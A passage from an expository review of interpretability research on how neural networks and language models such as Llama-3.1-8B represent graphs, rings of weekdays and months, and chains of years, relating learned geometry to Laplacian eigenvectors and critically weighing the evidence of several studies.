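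Weight decay can also discourage a lookup during training, as can dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The large experiments used a small weight decay of 0.01. To test whether the geometry depends on such pressures, the researchers trained a network with 512-dimensional vectors on a ring of 15 nodes.

| Initial spread of vector entries | Learning rate | Weight decay or dropout | Result |
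|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | none | geometry |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | none | weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | none | lookup |
| 1 | 0.1 | none | geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | weight decay of 10 | geometry with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | dropout of 0.4 | geometry with zigzags |

The first row shows that neither weight decay nor dropout is necessary for the geometry. The third row shows that the geometry isn't inevitable, and it differs from the second only in the size of the initial vectors. Under a low learning rate, large vectors change little relative to their size, so they may stay close to their random starting directions. The result for this ring therefore depends on ordinary training settings, and the geometry is not a general property of gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss.

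A lookup is also easy to find. Under a simple loss that rewards high logits on the edges, a single step of gradient descent adds $\Phi(a)\Phi(b)^\top$ to $W$ for every edge, which is exactly the table an associative memory needs. With the usual loss and frozen vectors, gradient descent learned the lookup for the tiny graphs in two steps. The geometry took about 100 steps to form on the tiny path-star graph, and about 200 in more detailed plots covering all four tiny graphs. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometry to form. Even so, they suggest that the network's reason for building a geometry is probably not that it can't find a lookup in time.

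Finally, a preference for shorter descriptions of the data would probably not lead training to place a ring of $n$ nodes on a circle. Listing each node's next neighbour takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. Placing the nodes on a circle takes two coordinates per node with about $n/2$ possible values each, or $2n\log_2(n/2)$ bits. For 15 nodes, that is 59 bits for the list and 87 for the circle. The total squared size of the weights differs between the two by at most about a factor of two. This informal argument applies to sparse graphs, where the number of edges is close to the number of nodes. In a dense social network, a geometry could be much shorter than a list of all the friendships.

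The experiments weaken the simplest explanations, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not rule out subtler ones. For example, training might favour solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss.

### Why the gradient vanishes on smooth patterns

To study the geometry without a competing lookup, they removed every layer between input and output. The remaining network is a one-step version of node2vec. It has one vector $v_i$ per node and uses it for both input and output, which is called weight tying. The probability it gives to node $j$ after node $i$ is

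$$Q_{ij} = \frac{e^{v_i\cdot v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_i\cdot v_k}} .$$

The loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log Q_{ij}$ over the correct answers. If training samples each node's neighbours equally often, the correct probabilities are the entries of the random-walk matrix $P$. When $V$ is the table of all the vectors, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by

$$\Delta V = \eta\, C V, \qquad C = (P - Q) + (P - Q)^\top .$$

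Training stops when $CV = 0$. $C$ itself can't reach zero, because the softmax always gives a node some probability of following itself, even though the correct probability is 0. So training can stop only if $C$ sends every pattern that remains in $V$ to zero.

For example, if the days in the weekday ring lie on a circle with squared radius 1.615, the dot product of two days depends only on how far apart they are. $P$, $Q$ and $C$ therefore all have the waves as eigenvectors.

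| Waves round the week | Eigenvalue of $P$ | Eigenvalue of $Q$ | Eigenvalue of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (pair) | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0 |
| 2 (pair) | −0.223 | 0.230 | −0.905 |
| 3 (pair) | −0.901 | 0.070 | −1.941 |

The circle consists only of the slowest pair, and $C$ is zero on that pair, so training stops. If the network's spare dimensions contain a little of the faster waves, the negative eigenvalues shrink those waves. The constant pattern doesn't affect the predictions, because it adds the same amount to every dot product and the softmax cancels it.

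For this ring, no other arrangement has a lower loss than this two-dimensional one, however many dimensions the network has. The loss is a convex function of the dot products, so every local minimum over them is a global minimum. For a problem of this type, $CV = 0$ and the absence of positive eigenvalues in $C$ are enough to guarantee that the solution is optimal.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed the same behaviour in networks with 100-dimensional vectors and no regularisation. On the 15-node ring and a 4 × 4 grid, the vectors ended up in only two dimensions. On all their small graphs, the vectors contracted onto the Fiedler vector and a few of the next smoothest eigenvectors, while $C$ approached zero on those eigenvectors. Earlier theories had attributed such a preference for a few leading eigenvectors, called spectral bias, to a limited number of dimensions, a penalty on the weights,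 stopping training early, or training data that covered several steps at once, but none of these was present in their networks.

The formula for $\Delta V$ has a proof, but the argument that training converges to smooth patterns on a general graph is informal. It assumes that the vectors start out nearly orthogonal, so $Q$ is close to the identity matrix and the eigenvalues of $C$ are negative or close to zero. As training makes the vectors less orthogonal, these eigenvalues rise. Those of the smoothest patterns reach zero first, and the less smooth patterns shrink in the meantime.

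The argument assumes that all nodes have similar degrees and vectors of similar length. It also relies on an unproved observation that the softmax leaves the eigenvectors approximately unchanged. On a ring, this holds exactly if the starting vectors are orthogonal and equally long, because the entries of all the matrices depend only on the distance between nodes. On other graphs, the evidence comes from small experiments. If degrees are uneven, $C$ can have a slightly positive eigenvalue for a nearly constant pattern. Training for too long could then make that pattern dominate, so training would have to stop early.

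### Zigzags

The weekday circle is the best solution for the two-layer network, but its predictions are poor. After Tuesday, the network gives a probability of 0.41 to Tuesday itself and 0.22 each to Monday and Wednesday. The correct probabilities are 0 for Tuesday and 0.5 each for Monday and Wednesday.

A network can correct this by subtracting from the logits a fast wave, such as one that goes round the week three times, so that neighbouring days have nearly opposite values. This lowers each day's logit for itself and raises those for its neighbours. A wave one fifth as strong as the weekday circle is enough to make the neighbours' logits higher than the day's own.

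The tied two-layer network can't multiply the fast wave by a negative number, for the same reason that node2vec's single vectors can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue. A network with separate input and output vectors can, and a deeper network with tied vectors can do it in a layer in between. In both cases the wave becomes part of the node vectors. Along some directions, neighbours then lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together, so a line drawn through the nodes in order zigzags.

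These patterns have negative eigenvalues in the adjacency matrix $A$. In theories with simpler losses, a network with separate input and output vectors ranks patterns by the absolute value of these eigenvalues, as in the earlier factorisations of random-walk matrices. On the weekday ring, the fastest pair comes before the calendar circle:

| Waves round the week | Eigenvalue of $A$ | With self-edges added |
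|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2 | 3 |
| 1 (pair) | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 (pair) | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 (pair) | −1.80 | −0.80 |

A self-edge joins a node to itself. If every node has one, predicting the same node again is sometimes correct, so subtracting a fast wave helps the network less. The self-edges raise every eigenvalue of $A$ by 1, which puts the calendar circle first again. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added self-edges to the 15-node ring, the zigzags largely disappeared from a three-layer network's vectors, and they report that this usually happens.

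Self-edges don't change the Laplacian, because they add the same amount to $D$ and $A$. So $L$ predicts the same smooth circle with or without them, but the leading PCs of a network trained without self-edges can be zigzags. These are also eigenvectors of the ring's Laplacian, but from the opposite end of the spectrum. A zigzag approximately divides the nodes into two sets, with most edges running between the sets. Nobody yet knows whether this helps a network reason about the graph.

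### A mixture of geometry and lookup

The two-layer network's vectors closely match the Laplacian eigenvectors, while the transformers' vectors form rougher versions of the same shapes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer has the same spectral bias but mixes the resulting geometry with some associative memory. This is plausible, since the tied two-layer network has no separate place to store a lookup table. But the two-layer analysis doesn't cover competition between geometric and associative memory, and in a deeper network the eigenvectors can affect one another during training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also have no way to measure how much of a deep network's memory is of each kind.

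Success also depends on the graph and the training data. On a harder graph, where every node after the root branches in two, accuracy was much lower when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths, though still above chance. On the large path-star graphs, the transformer needed edges in both directions to find paths from the root, although a geometry formed on the tiny graphs with edges in only one direction.

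Facts in natural language involve many different relations, and combining them is harder than the path-star task, where every step uses the same relation and the answer is always on the same ray as the question. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), ordinary transformers have difficulty with questions that chain several stored facts.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses "geometric" in a different sense. It studies random facts that link subjects to attributes through several relations. Each subject's vector is a sum of the vectors of its attributes, and a small network selects the attribute that fits the relation in the question. These vectors are organised, but random facts have no smooth large-scale pattern for a Laplacian to predict. Interventions in small trained models confirm this mechanism, but the evidence from pretrained language models is only correlational.

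### Shortest paths and the line graph

A transformer may represent a graph's edges instead of its nodes. In the line graph of a graph, each original edge becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if the original edges share an endpoint. The line graph of a chain from Monday to Sunday is a chain of six nodes, from Monday–Tuesday to Saturday–Sunday.

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Each prompt listed the edges of a graph and named a start and a target, so the network had to get the graph from the prompt instead of from its weights. The network reached 99.42% accuracy on about 500,000 test examples, using graphs that weren't in the training data. One-layer networks couldn't learn the task.

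A marker token followed each edge in the prompt, and the researchers represented the edge by the network's vector at that marker after the first layer. They averaged the distances between these vectors over 100 relabelled and shuffled versions of each graph, then compared the averages with distances in the spectral embedding of the line graph, using the degree-corrected Laplacian. The cosine similarity between the two sets of distances was 0.928, 0.907 and 0.909 for networks with one, two and four attention heads (the parts that gather information from other tokens), using four principal components and four eigenvectors. With eight heads it was 0.826, using 20 principal components and seven eigenvectors.

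Each figure is the highest over all combinations of up to 20 PCs and 20 eigenvectors, so interpreting it would require a shuffled baseline. The comparison also uses distances, which can agree well even when individual PCs and eigenvectors don't match.

In the second layer, some heads attended mainly to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. This suggested a simple algorithm, which Cohen and colleagues call Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target, finds the closest pair in the spectral embedding, and moves along that pair's edge at the current node.

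Suppose the route on the weekday chain goes from Tuesday to Saturday. The line graph's Fiedler vector can be scaled to give 0.97 to Monday–Tuesday, 0.71 to Tuesday–Wednesday, −0.71 to Friday–Saturday and −0.97 to Saturday–Sunday. The Tuesday edge and Saturday edge with the closest values are Tuesday–Wednesday and Friday–Saturday, so the algorithm moves to Wednesday.

The algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32% of the test examples, nearly the same as the network. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the others needed more eigenvectors. The researchers appear to have increased the number for each graph until the algorithm succeeded, which would inflate the 99.32%. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the network uses this algorithm, since any good method would score close to 100%. It would be stronger evidence if moving one edge's vector changed the route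 the network chose.

Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the network would need more dimensions than the largest graph has edges (45 for ten nodes). A network with 32 dimensions failed and one with 64 succeeded. When they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, the 32-dimensional network could learn, but at 35 edges it failed. The prediction was right, but four smooth eigenvectors would fit easily into 32 dimensions, so the results fit a network that gives each edge its own direction at least as well as one that stores only a few smooth patterns.

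## Language models that read a walk through a graph in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues trained their shortest-path network on lists of edges. An ordinary language model has had no such training, but it can still learn a new graph from its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Park and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 32 layers. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. The prompt was the sequence of words visited by a random walk on the grid, with no mention of the grid itself. They also tried rings and a hexagonal lattice of 30 words. For the rings, the prompt was a series of randomly chosen neighbouring pairs instead of a walk.

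### The grid in the activations

After 1,400 words, the first two principal components of the averaged activations at layer 26 formed the grid. The words' ordinary meanings still had some influence in the early layers. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

The first two principal components had cosine similarities with the Laplacian eigenvectors $v_2$ and $v_3$, respectively, of 0.950 and 0.954 on the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 on the ring, and 0.745 and 0.755 on the hexagonal lattice. An unrelated pattern on 16 words would typically score about 0.2. The ring's figures come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues chose because the ring was visible there.

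Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbours. Spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words of the grid would score 0.19 on average. As the prompt got longer, the Dirichlet energy of the averaged activations fell and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They conclude that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

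They also considered whether the model could be repeating what it had seen. On a ring of 50 words, about 87% of the words have appeared at least once after 100 words of text, and 60% at least twice. If a model copied perfectly after one or two sightings, its accuracy would rise in step with these percentages as the text got longer. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out perfect copying, but an imperfect copier that needs many repetitions could also start slowly.

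On larger grids, the faster rise began later, and its starting point followed a power law in the grid's size. Park and colleagues suggest a comparison with percolation, where a network suddenly becomes connected as it gains random edges. Until then, the lowest-energy patterns only show which piece each node belongs to. They call the analogy loose, and it suits the rings better than the grids, because the edges crossed by a single walk are always connected, whereas randomly chosen pairs start out as separate pieces.

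The weekday experiment shows that the largest components need not be the ones that matter for the task. The calendar ring appeared in larger components than the shuffled ring, which appeared only in PCs 3 and 4, yet the energy on the new graph fell in those two. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but soon did so less, and with enough text they followed the shuffled order.

### Repeated averaging over neighbours

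Why would a language model lower the energy of a graph it has only just met? Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, trace it to attention. An attention head gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. Yang and colleagues don't explain how the model chooses the weights. They assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds:

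- attention to occurrences of the same word, with total weight $\rho_A$
- attention to occurrences of its neighbours on the graph, with total weight $\rho_B$
- attention to all words
- attention to the first position in the prompt

In the first three kinds, each word receives attention roughly in proportion to how often it has appeared, and early positions can't receive too large a share. Under these assumptions, all the activations for one word converge to a single vector as the prompt grows. If $z_x$ is the vector for word $x$, attention changes it to

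$$z'_x = \rho_A z_x + \rho_B \sum_y P'_{xy} z_y + \text{a vector shared by all words}.$$

Here $P'$ is the random-walk matrix after each edge's weight is multiplied by the frequencies of its two words. After mean-centring removes the shared vector, each layer multiplies an eigenvector of $P'$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $\rho_A + \rho_B\mu$, so smooth patterns grow relative to jagged ones.

Real transformers add the output of attention to the existing activation, which increases $\rho_A$ by 1. If each layer gives 10% of its attention to neighbours on the weekday ring and none to the same word, it multiplies the slowest pair of waves by 1.062 and the next pair by 0.978. If the two circles start equally wide and nothing else interferes, the first is 14 times as wide as the second after 32 layers.

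The grid is bipartite, so it has a checkerboard pattern with an eigenvalue of −1. With attention to neighbours alone, this pattern would flip sign at each layer but shrink no faster than the smooth patterns. The weight on the same word also prevents this, because adding the existing activation makes the checkerboard pattern shrink faster than the smooth ones.

The main theorem also covers the other steps in a transformer, which process each position separately, provided they don't stretch jagged patterns so much more than smooth ones that they cancel the effect of attention. Under this condition, the jagged patterns shrink to zero relative to the leading ones as first the prompt length and then the number of layers goes to infinity.

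The proof therefore applies to a real model only if its attention has the assumed form. Yang and colleagues found that over 72% of the attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B went to the same word, to graph neighbours or to the first position. They give no separate figure for neighbours, which matters most because attention to the first position adds the same vector to every word and so doesn't affect the geometry. The check also doesn't test whether attention is proportional to word frequency.

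Yang and colleagues regard the falling energy as a result of this process, not as the model's objective. They point out that the model could easily reach zero energy by giving every word the same vector, but it doesn't. When they scaled Llama's representations to the same total size at each layer, the overall energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose.

They also tested a prediction about noise by replacing the next word in a walk with a random one 1% of the time. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions contained no forbidden steps. This fits a bias towards smooth patterns, but a model that copied the most common successor of each word would also ignore rare errors.

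Their explanation that the frequency weighting in $P'$ compresses the grid's edges is less convincing. In the middle rows of a 4 × 4 grid, the smoothest eigenvectors of $P'$ make the inner gap 1.36 times as wide as the outer ones, slightly less than the 1.41 that the ordinary Laplacian gives.

### Copying the previous word

A simpler explanation needs only one round of averaging. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama solves the task with an induction circuit, a well-known mechanism for repeating pairs of words. The circuit has two types of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. When a word appears again, an induction head uses this information to find the words that followed it earlier and raises their probability. If "bird" once followed "apple", the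 circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every such prediction in a walk is a valid neighbour, so the model can solve the task without a map of the graph.

The map still appears as a side effect of the first step. The previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, so averaging a word's activations over a walk gives its own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors.

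To see what this does to the principal components, start with a table $X$ of random vectors, one row per word. Adding the neighbours' average gives

$$\tilde X = (I + P)X .$$

Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions have almost the same length and are almost at right angles. Their table of dot products, $XX^\top$, is therefore close to $cI$ for some constant $c$. After mixing, the dot products are

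$$\tilde X\tilde X^\top = (I+P)\,XX^\top (I+P)^\top \approx c\,(I+P)(I+P)^\top .$$

If every node has the same degree, $P$ is symmetric. An eigenvector $v$ of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $(I+P)v = (1+\lambda)v$, and applying $I+P$ a second time gives

$$(I+P)(I+P)^\top v = (1+\lambda)^2 v .$$

The principal components are therefore the eigenvectors of $P$, with variances proportional to $(1+\lambda)^2$. Since $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, the smoothest patterns always come first. For the weekday ring, the variances are:

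| Waves round the week | $\lambda$ | Unmixed | One round of mixing | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pair) | 0.623 | 1 | 2.64 | 6.95 |
| 2 (pair) | −0.223 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 3 (pair) | −0.901 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

One round of mixing puts 81% of the variance in the first two components, so seven unrelated vectors already form a clear circle.

On the open grid, the nodes' degrees differ and the components match the eigenvectors of $P$ only approximately. The first two components have variances of about 3.2 each and the third 2.3, so the first two account for 37% of the total variance, compared with 13% before mixing. Arditi ran this experiment with 16 random vectors, and one round of mixing produced a recognisable grid.

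The calculation also shows that a close match with the Laplacian reveals little about the mechanism, because it doesn't require the model to have inferred a grid. On the 4 × 4 grid, the first two components of the mixed vectors should have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with $v_2$ and $v_3$, up to rotation, compared with 0.95 for the activations that Park and colleagues measured.

The spacing of the words could be more informative. One round of mixing makes the inner gap in the middle rows about twice as wide as the outer gaps, while the repeated averaging that Yang and colleagues describe makes it 1.36 times as wide.

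Neighbour mixing would also explain why the shuffled weekday ring appears in the third and fourth principal components rather than the first two. Mixing amplifies smooth patterns on the new graph, but the weekday vectors already form a calendar circle. If that circle is large enough at the start, it can still dominate the first two components after a moderate boost to the new ring.

Arditi studied only the grid, but the pairs in the ring prompts offer another test. The second word of a pair follows its neighbour, while the first follows a random word from the previous pair. On average, this halves the mixing with neighbours and changes the weight to $(1+\lambda/2)^2$. On a ring of ten words, the main circle would be 1.22 times as wide as the next, compared with 1.38 times for a walk.

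### Switching off attention heads

To find out which heads the task depends on, Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behave like each type on repeated random text. Arditi then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero while the model read 1,400-word walks on the grid.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the first two PCs |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
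| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | intact |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose slowly as the prompt got longer. Without the previous-token heads, it stopped improving.

The result for the 32 induction heads shows that the grid alone is not enough to do the task well. Switching off the previous-token heads damages both the grid and the copying, so that test can't show whether the model needs the grid. Sharing these heads as a first step could also explain why energy falls before accuracy rises, since they have to act before induction heads can use their output.

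Individual activations give further evidence of mixing. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its activation tended to lie between the average position of "math" and that of the preceding word.

Arditi acknowledges that the account is incomplete. A real head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and a single head can't pass on the whole vector. The account also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, when previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. The averages always cover the same number of recent words, so longer prompts don't give a better sample of each word's neighbours. Something in the activations must change as the prompt grows, and Arditi suggests that the theory of repeated averaging may explain it.

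### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues moved one word to another word's position on the leading components. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top guess was then a neighbour of that other word.

| | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components replaced | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components replaced | 77% | 68% | 42% |

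These components affect the output, but they also help distinguish the words from one another, so replacing them may just make the model process one word as the other. An induction circuit would then retrieve the successors of the wrong word and produce the same result without using distances on the grid.

The same problem affects a test that removes the geometry. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) identified three directions that held most of the grid across ten runs with the same words in the same places. Deleting them from Llama's activations reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Accuracy was 28% with the top 32 previous-token heads switched off, and 20% with the three directions deleted as well. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how copying works and not merely a side effect.

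However, three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost no information about any word. A fairer control would delete three directions that separate the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

Lepori and colleagues asked instead whether a model can use the structure for anything other than continuing the walk. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2 on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. All the models usually developed the expected geometry.

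In the first task, the models had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that they only had to continue it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few formatting tokens later. The geometry was about equally good in both cases, and longer walks didn't help.

Copying could explain this difference. An induction head looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text. If the model is continuing the walk, the current token is the last word of the walk, but after a user's message it is a formatting marker.

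In the second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt contained the walk followed by examples of a rule such as "move two steps down". If "city" is two places above "wing" on the grid, this rule turns "city" into "wing". The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models got about 40% right for rules of one and two steps.

Guessing a neighbour at random would score 33.3% on the one-step rule. On the two-step rule, the six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, and the correct answer is one of the remaining three, so a model that only avoided repeating words could also score 33%. The results therefore provide little evidence that the models used the grid.

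The rule was not the models' main difficulty, since some scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. The geometry was also weaker in the examples than in the walk, so the models may not have carried it over to the words where they needed it. Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as largely inert.

They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did much better than the smaller models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid.

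### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers structure. They gave it prompts that alternated between walks on a 4 × 4 grid and walks on a ring of 16 words. When both graphs used the same words and the prompt contained an equal mixture of the two walks, the activations showed both shapes, in separate planes at right angles. They argue that copying local transitions would have blended the two graphs into one shape. The right angles don't support this argument, because principal components are always at right angles to one another.

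To test cause and effect, they paired a prompt from one graph with a prompt from the other, both ending in the same word. They copied the final activation from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards that word's neighbours in the first graph. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch. Across 200 pairs, the average score was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

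The last figure is unsurprising, because only one layer remains after that point and the final activation largely determines the answer. Kowalyshyn and colleagues give more weight to the result for neighbours whose edges never appeared in the second prompt. The model came to favour these too, though only in the later layers. But the transplanted activation comes from a prompt that did show those edges. A 1,400-word walk crosses each of the grid's 24 edges about 58 times, so the activation may already contain successors the model had copied.

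Their steering experiment is harder to explain by copying. They subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, then added five times the difference to new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 0.019, and a vector made with shuffled graph labels by −0.006. So the model does carry some general information about which graph it is reading. However, the steering had much less effect on edges missing from the prompt, which a model with a full map should be able to supply.

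One of their measurements, the normalised energy, rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones, although they expected it to fall as the model learned the graph. Equidistant vectors would score 1.07 on their scale, so neighbours were closer than average throughout, but they didn't move closer as the prompt grew.

### Orders stated in words

A prompt can also state a graph directly instead of showing walks through it. David and Fomin told eight models that the days of the week now had a different order. In Gemma-31B, the largest model, the average RSA score was 0.87 for the new ring of days and −0.03 for the calendar ring. The new order also scored higher for months (0.81 to 0.05) and hours on a clock (0.82 to −0.05). The nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen kept the calendar ring, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had formed the grids from random walks, didn't form the new ring.

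The two studies measured activations at different points in the prompt, which is why this result seems to contradict the experiment in which the calendar order remained dominant. Park and colleagues averaged activations at the weekday names, while David and Fomin used the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Gemma-31B also still had the calendar order at the weekday name, and the new order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence.

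The shape also depended on the instructions. When the prompt arranged the same seven days as a family tree, the ring disappeared and the days separated by their level in the tree.

Mixing each word with the one before it can't easily explain these results, because the prompt doesn't contain a long walk and the measurement comes from the end of the sentence. The last activation might instead reflect the answer the model is about to give. Some of the questions asked for the next day in the new order, so the answers alone could produce a ring. But the new order also appeared when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story about it.

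## Weekdays, months and years in language models

A prompt can change how a model arranges the weekdays, but the model has to learn the calendar order in training. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with a search that used no list of days or months. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored how hard each group's points were to split into simpler parts. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

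### Arithmetic on the calendar

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

They then changed the day inside the two larger models. They trained a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they replaced the activation with the average over all the prompts plus Friday's point in the plane of the circle, so the only information about the day left at that position was a place on the circle. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a Friday prompt. A circle fitted in the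 plane from the autoencoder's weekday group worked nearly as well.

These models therefore use this plane to determine the day, but they may find the answer with a lookup table rather than add by rotating around the circle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models add months by rotating around a circle. With rotation, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January. Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year and only 55% correctly when it passed December. The paper proposes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition. It would treat November as 11, add 4, and then have trouble converting 15 to March.

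The paper's overall scores imply that its questions went up to 24 months ahead. For questions up to 12 months ahead, about two thirds of the sums that passed December were right. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, 78 of the 144 month questions pass December, and Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144. The difficulty of sums that pass December may therefore depend on the model version, the wording or the scoring. Engels and colleagues counted only month names as possible answers.

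### Months as a weighted ring

Karkada and colleagues explain the circle's shape by how often words occur together, which they counted in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. How often two months appear together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. The table of these values is therefore a weighted ring in which every pair of months has an edge, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the ring.

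The strength of the relation falls roughly exponentially with the interval. (A mention of January near April could mean the January before or the one after, so the theory adds up the contributions from every year.) When there are many words on the ring, the coordinates of word $i$ on the PCs are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\big(a_1\cos k_1x_i,\ a_1\sin k_1x_i,\ a_2\cos k_2x_i,\ a_2\sin k_2x_i,\ \dots\big), \qquad a_m = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_m^2}} .$$

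- $n$ is the number of words on the ring.
- $x_i$ is the word's place in the year, which runs from −1 to 1.
- $k_m = \pi m$ is the frequency of the wave that goes round the year $m$ times.
- $\sigma$ is the interval over which the strength falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.
- $a_m$ is the amplitude, which sets the width of the $m$-th circle.

The amplitude falls as the frequency rises, so the calendar circle always comes first. A larger $\sigma$ makes it wider relative to the others, but never more than twice as wide as the second circle.

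For a finite number of words, the exact formula is closely related to the Laplacian. Let $q$ be the factor by which the strength falls from one month to the next, and let $\lambda_m = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi m/n)$ be the eigenvalue of the plain ring. A little algebra turns the formula of Karkada and colleagues into

$$a_m^2 \ \propto\ \frac{1}{(1-q)^2 + q\lambda_m} .$$

A table with edges between all pairs of months acts as a spectral filter on the ring that joins only neighbouring months. If edge strength falls by a factor of $e$ every three months, $q$ is 0.72 and the calendar circle is 1.7 times as wide as the second circle. Apart from scale, the table is the successor representation of a random walk on the plain ring, with $\gamma = 2q/(1+q^2)$, or 0.95 in this example.

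Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the co-occurrence table and compared the predicted shape with the vectors. This is a stricter test than fitting a circle to the vectors. The months formed the predicted circle both in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In three dimensions, the second pair of waves bends the circle into a saddle. The relative sizes of the waves matched the prediction, but their absolute scale usually did not. One reason is that the real table has many negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

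"May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left the month out when they computed the principal components of the word embeddings. The ambiguity also put May out of place in the language model when the prompt was only the month's name. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers.

### Years as a chain

The years from 1700 to 2020 form a chain, and their co-occurrence also falls roughly exponentially with distance. Three years in a row are enough to show how this relates to the Laplacian. Let the strength halve with each step, and call the table $K$:

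$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14\\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \tfrac43\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & 0\\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac54 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every pair of years has an entry in $K$, but in the inverse the only entries off the diagonal are between neighbours. The matrix in the last brackets is $\tfrac14 I + \tfrac12 L + \tfrac14 E$, where $L$ is the Laplacian of the plain chain and $E$ has a 1 for each end node and zeros elsewhere. For a chain of any length,

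$$K^{-1} = \frac{(1-q)^2 I + qL + q(1-q)E}{1-q^2} .$$

A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, with reciprocal eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors of $K$ with the largest eigenvalues are the smoothest eigenvectors of the matrix on the right. The term in $I$ doesn't affect the eigenvectors. Only $E$ makes them differ from the plain chain's eigenvectors, by adding energy to patterns with large values at the two ends.

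With many closely spaced years, the same relation becomes the identity that Karkada and colleagues use in their proof:

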